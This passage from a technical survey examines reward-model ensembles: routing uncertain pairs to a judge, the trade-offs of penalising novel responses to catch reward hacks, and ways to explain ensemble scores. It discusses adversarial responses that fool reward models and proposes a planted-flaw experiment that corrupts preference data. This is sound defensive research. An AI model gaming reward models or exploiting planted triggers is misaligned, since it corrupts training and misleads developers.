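| Benchmark and share of pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench, 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
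| RM-Bench, 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench, 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Compared with using no judge, having the judge decide every pair raised accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3% on RewardBench and from 68.0% to 88.1% on RM-Bench. Sending the judge the remaining 56% of RM-Bench pairs would have added 6.2 points, all from pairs on which the reward model had been relatively confident. Distance-aware uncertainty reduces the number of confident mistakes, but many remain.

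Judging 44% of the RM-Bench pairs took about half as long as judging all of them, and six times as long as using the reward model alone. Using the judge improved trained policies only slightly. The policy trained with 18% of comparisons sent to the judge won 29.8% of the time on Arena-Hard, against 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no judge.

The choice of uncertainty signal can decide whether it is worthwhile to send some prompts to a better source of judgement. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) did this for a quarter of 500 prompts. Choosing the prompts with the smallest margins between candidates' scores captured 5% of the best possible gain, because a small margin can mean that the candidates are about equally good. Choosing the prompts where the first judge gave the widest confidence intervals captured 26%.

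A stronger judge can also share the flaw. In Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on Llama-Nemotron, people considered the adversarial response worse 83% of the time, but Llama 3 405B did so only 24% of the time, possibly because it belongs to the same model family as the target. Sending those responses to that judge would have confirmed most of the errors.

### The cost of false alarms

A penalty on novelty can also lower the scores of excellent answers, such as an original proof or an unexpected but apt metaphor, because they may lie far from the preference data. Yu and colleagues argue that methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original policy block better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty is open to the same objection, since accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates fell from 81.0% when the check had 80% of the weight to 79.8% when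 it had all of it. The loss is probably larger for creative work, which lacks the standard methods and single correct answers of school mathematics.

Whether a novelty check is worth its false alarms depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidates is a reward hack, 1 in 100 is unusual and excellent, and the rest are ordinary. The developer picks the candidate with the highest reward. The reward model scores hacks highest and excellent answers next, and the novelty check rejects both. With 16 candidates, the check prevents a hack on 1.6% of prompts and loses an excellent answer on 14.6%, so it is worthwhile only if a hack does more than nine times as much harm as an excellent answer does good. With 1,000 candidates, it prevents a hack on 63% of prompts and loses an excellent answer on 37%, so it is worthwhile even if a hack does somewhat less harm than an excellent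 answer does good.

Adversarial training carries a similar risk because it labels the unusual response as worse without a person checking. When people judged the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, they did not consider the adversarial response worse in 21% of cases. Training on those pairs would teach a reward model to give lower scores to responses that people found no worse.

Sending flagged responses to a person or an independent judge avoids much of this problem, because good answers can then keep their high scores. In the example above, the reviewer would see 11 of every 1,000 candidates, 10 of them excellent.

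## Explaining an ensemble's scores

If a response gets a suspiciously high reward, a developer will want to know why before training on it. With an ensemble, that means finding which members raised the score and which features of the response caused them to do so. It also matters whether the explanation holds on inputs the developer hasn't studied.

### Which members drove the score

The mean is easy to explain because it divides exactly among the members. In the earlier example, five members gave response B scores of 3.0, 2.8, 2.9, 0.2 and −0.9. The mean is 1.60, of which the first member contributes 0.60 and the last −0.18. These amounts include each member's prompt offset, so it is safer to divide the difference between two candidates' mean scores. B's mean is 0.60 higher than response A's, and the members contribute 0.40, 0.34, 0.40, −0.20 and −0.34 to that difference.

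For other aggregation rules, a developer can calculate how much the combined reward changes when one member's score for B rises slightly. The table gives this change per point. The exponential rule is the formula Hahami and colleagues derived.

| Rule | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
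| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exponential rule, α = 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

When the ensemble's reward is the minimum of its members' scores, explaining B's reward means explaining the fifth member's score alone, and a small edit to a response can change which member scores lowest. Response A has scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. If rewording a sentence raises the fifth member's score from 0.8 to 1.0, the minimum becomes the third member's score of 0.9. The rewards before and after the edit then come from two different models, whose scores may have different prompt offsets and different explanations.

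The variance penalty can make the reward fall when a member's score rises. Raising member j's score slightly changes the reward by (1 − 2λ(r_j − m))/k per point, which is negative if that score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. At λ = 0.5, this applies to scores more than one point above the mean, as three of B's five scores are. If making B sound more confident raises those three scores and leaves the other two unchanged, it lowers B's reward.

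### Inside the networks

To explain a score from the inside, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, starts from the last step of the calculation:

score = w·h + b

In this formula, h is the network's final representation of the response, and w contains the weights of the scoring layer. Each attention block and feed-forward block adds a vector to h. Apart from a normalisation step, the score is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution from each block and a small remainder from the input. A 32-layer model has 64 blocks, and an ensemble of five such models has 320.

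Contributions are hard to match across members. Rotating h and w together leaves every score unchanged, so two networks can represent the same information along different directions. The 17th number in h might track politeness in one member and nothing recognisable in another. Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model should stay roughly aligned, but there is no reason to expect this of members from separate pretraining runs.

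Linear heads on a shared, frozen network avoid this problem. Because they all take the same input h, the mean of their scores equals the score of a single head with the average weights w̄. The variance between members is the average of ((w_j − w̄)·h)², so a developer can see which parts of h cause disagreement.

Averaging the members' weights, as Ramé and colleagues do, produces a single network, so every method for explaining a single reward model works on it. But inspecting the merged network doesn't reveal which member learned a feature.

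Even for a single network, dividing a score exactly among its blocks can mislead about which blocks affect the score most. Nadaf examined two 8-billion-parameter reward models, ArmoRM and one from Skywork. The last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs for each kind of question. Nadaf then took one pair of each kind and replaced each block's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, replacing the last feed-forward block's output barely changed the score, although that block had contributed 5.6 points. Replacing the first feed-forward block's output changed the score by 30 points. Across the six tests, the rank correlation between a block's contribution and the effect of replacing its output averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

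The last block may add about the same amount to both responses' scores, which would raise the scores without affecting the preference. This explanation is simpler than Nadaf's suggestion that other blocks compensate when a late block changes, and no block comes after the last one to compensate for it. The 30-point change is hard to interpret because the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was only 6.4 points, and because replacing an early output disrupts the input to every later block. These results are another reason to explain differences between candidates rather than single scores.

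### Editing the response

A developer can avoid these difficulties by editing the response and measuring how the score changes. This requires only the scores, so it works for any ensemble and any aggregation rule.

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o edit pairs of responses along 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o made the reward model's preferred response worse or the other response better, changing as little else as possible. If an edit reversed the reward model's preference, they counted the attribute as important to that preference.

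Jiang and colleagues compared three small open reward models. Two have the same DeBERTa architecture and differ only in their training data, while the third is based on Pythia. The comparison used only pairs on which all three models agreed, so an ensemble of them would have been unanimous. For each model, they ranked the attributes by how often worsening the preferred response in that attribute reversed the preference. The table gives the correlations between these rankings (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones).

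| Models compared | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa 1 and DeBERTa 2 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| DeBERTa 1 and Pythia | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeBERTa 2 and Pythia | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

On harmless dialogue, the second DeBERTa model agreed with the others for largely different reasons. It was the only one trained on that dataset, which suggests that the method detects a real difference. The differences were much smaller, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.73, when GPT-4o improved the other response instead.

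In one pair, the preferred response declined to reveal who owned a phone number, and the other tried to find out. For the first DeBERTa model, each of the five edits that lowered the score most reversed the preference, including one that made the refusal less assertive. For the second, only two of the top five reversed it, the edits for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference has a more trustworthy basis. However, a model that starts with a wider gap between the two responses' scores will reverse its preference less often, regardless of what that preference is based on, so the number of reversals is weaker evidence than the ranking of the attributes.

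Edits by a language model also tend to change more than the intended attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. A language model first removes the attribute from a response, then puts it back. The estimated effect for that response is

effect = r(rewrite with the attribute restored) − r(rewrite without the attribute)

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so its usual side effects should cancel out. To test this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should not affect the reward. One such review scored −7.6, and GPT-4o fixed its typos while rewriting it to start with a consonant, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, and it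 still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero.

On leading reward models, simply comparing long responses with short ones gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did, so part of the well-known length bias may come from how researchers measured it. RATE's correction assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change. If GPT-4o adds jargon when lengthening a response and removes it when shortening one, RATE will count the effect of jargon as an effect of length.

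An attribute's effect on an ensemble's mean reward is the average of its effects on the members' rewards. Its effect on the minimum reward can't be found by averaging, so a developer has to compute the minimum separately for each rewritten text.

### Searching all short answers

The attributes in these two methods come from a researcher's list, so neither method can discover a preference that nobody thought to test. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma scored about 256,000.

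Two models from the same developer gave very different results. One gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, while the other ranked "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

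The search is exhaustive only for single-token answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are 16 billion two-token answers and about 2 × 10^15 three-token ones. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based search. It found high-scoring strings, which were often ungrammatical, but it may have missed others that score higher.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for a reward model's internal features without a list of attributes or a search over answers. The autoencoder learns to represent a network's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally has one recognisable meaning. *SAFER* (2025) applies one to a trained reward model to find features related to safety, and tests these features by using them to corrupt and clean preference data.

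Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model itself. Their largest model, SARM-4B, keeps the first half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An encoder turns the 4,096 numbers in its internal vector into 65,536 features and sets all but the 192 strongest to zero. The score is then

score = Σ w_i·z_i

where z_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its weight. SARM-4B scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a larger Skywork model of the previous generation, so the design didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Increasing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts and barely changed the others.

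GPT-4o named the features after reading texts that activated them, and some of the names look doubtful. The feature called "ethical considerations" was also active on a routine closing line inviting further questions. The one called "derogatory and offensive" was active on a mild joke about people from different countries in a bar. The score can be divided exactly into features, but interpreting the result depends on how well these names describe them.

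None of these papers applies its method to an ensemble with a combined score. Jiang and Christian come closest, since they compare separate reward models on the same inputs. Sparse autoencoders would be the hardest to adapt, because each separately trained network would need its own dictionary, and feature 500 in one dictionary would have no connection to feature 500 in another.

### Heads and experts with names

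Some reward models have parts with names from the start. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced, has 19 linear heads on one frozen network. Each head predicts a rating such as helpfulness, honesty or code readability. A small gating network reads the prompt and gives the heads non-negative weights g_i that add up to one. The final score is

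score = Σ g_i·(r_i − λ_i·r_verbosity)

The weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every candidate, and the score difference between two candidates is exactly the sum of the heads' weighted differences. ArmoRM scored 89.0% on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary reward model whose network it uses.

But a head's name describes the ratings it learned from, not what it computes. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for the honesty head, so at best the head predicts the honesty rating GPT-4 would give a response. It can do that using any feature that correlates with high ratings. Wang and colleagues found that most of the heads' scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so the formula subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score. They chose each λ_i to make this correlation zero on one dataset, UltraFeedback.

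This correction can fail on other data. Suppose that on the reference data true quality rises by 0.5 points per unit of verbosity, and a head adds an unjustified 0.3 points per unit. Removing all correlation between the head's score and verbosity requires λ = 0.8. On data where quality is unrelated to verbosity, the corrected score then falls by 0.5 points per unit, so the head is now biased against long answers.

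The heads' names are least reliable on unfamiliar kinds of response, because each head learned only from the datasets that contained its rating. ArmoRM's safety head learned from one dataset of about 30,000 examples, so its score for a piece of software is an extrapolation. Wang and colleagues tested only ArmoRM's accuracy, not whether each head measures the quality it is named after. A developer could test this by using RATE's double rewrites to change only the honesty of a response, then checking whether the honesty head's score changes more than the other heads' scores.

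Directions inside a network can have misleading names too. Nadaf used contrasting texts to find directions for six concepts in the Skywork model and measured how closely each matched the scoring weights w. The directions for confidence and hedging matched w almost equally, at 0.26 and 0.25, even though the two concepts are near opposites. Both directions probably capture something else that the texts had in common.

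Quan (2024) uses named experts differently in *DMoERM*, where a router sends each conversation to one of five groups of experts by task type. The group for role play has six LoRA adapters, each trained on one ability, such as empathy or conversational sense. Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, labeled the pairs of responses, and Quan kept only those on which it gave the same verdict when the order of the responses was swapped.

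During this stage, each expert has a head that scores the ability it covers. Quan then removes these heads and trains a small network to turn the experts' internal vectors into one reward. The final reward therefore contains no empathy score, and the combining network can use anything in the empathy expert's vector, including features unrelated to empathy. Quan argues that this captures relationships between abilities that separate scores would miss. Quan also suggests that the design is easier to interpret but doesn't test this.

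Adding the experts raised accuracy on role play from 56% to 68%. In best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates, DMoERM showed no overoptimisation, while ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty all showed some. ArmoRM's heads are more useful to a developer who wants explanations, because they remain part of the final score.

### Explanations on rare inputs

Apart from the single-token search, these methods study a sample of texts, so their results may not hold for other texts. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the first DeBERTa model was most similar to Pythia on harmless dialogue but to the second DeBERTa model on HelpSteer2.

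Average effects can also hide a large effect on a rare prompt. Suppose that adding a certain phrase raises the score by 20 points on one prompt in 10,000 and changes nothing on the rest. The average effect is 0.002 points, so a developer would reasonably conclude that the phrase doesn't matter. But on that one prompt, best-of-n would almost always pick a candidate that contained it.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no description because they were rarely active or the sample of texts was too small.

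Comparing ensemble members could reveal some of these features without a text that contains them. Suppose five linear heads read the same frozen set of sparse features and start from different random weights. Without a penalty on large weights, a feature that never appears in the preference data would keep its random starting weight in each head. A developer could list the features whose weights differ most between heads, then search for texts that activate them.

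This comparison reveals features that the preference data left undetermined, but not those to which the data gave the same wrong weight in every member. Christian and colleagues' results include likely examples of both. The high score for "sonder" stands out in a comparison of the two models from the same developer. The low scores for minority groups recur across models, so comparing the models would not reveal them as errors.

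Those errors became clear only when Christian and colleagues brought in human judgements from a website where over 12,000 visitors had compared about 7,500 people, things and ideas. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear too often in rejected training examples, which would push every member's weights in the same direction.

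Making members easy to compare also conflicts with making them different. A developer can directly compare the weights of heads on a shared network, but those heads will all miss any feature the network doesn't represent. To compare separately pretrained members, the developer has to score the same texts with each one, and needs a text that contains the rare feature. Matching the members' internal features by the texts that activate them also requires such a text.

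None of these papers reports an experiment with planted flaws, which would show how much these comparisons can reveal. Researchers could corrupt the preference data so that a rare phrase earns a high reward from either one member of an ensemble or all five. A second team, unaware of the phrase, would then look for it using the members' scores, weights or both.
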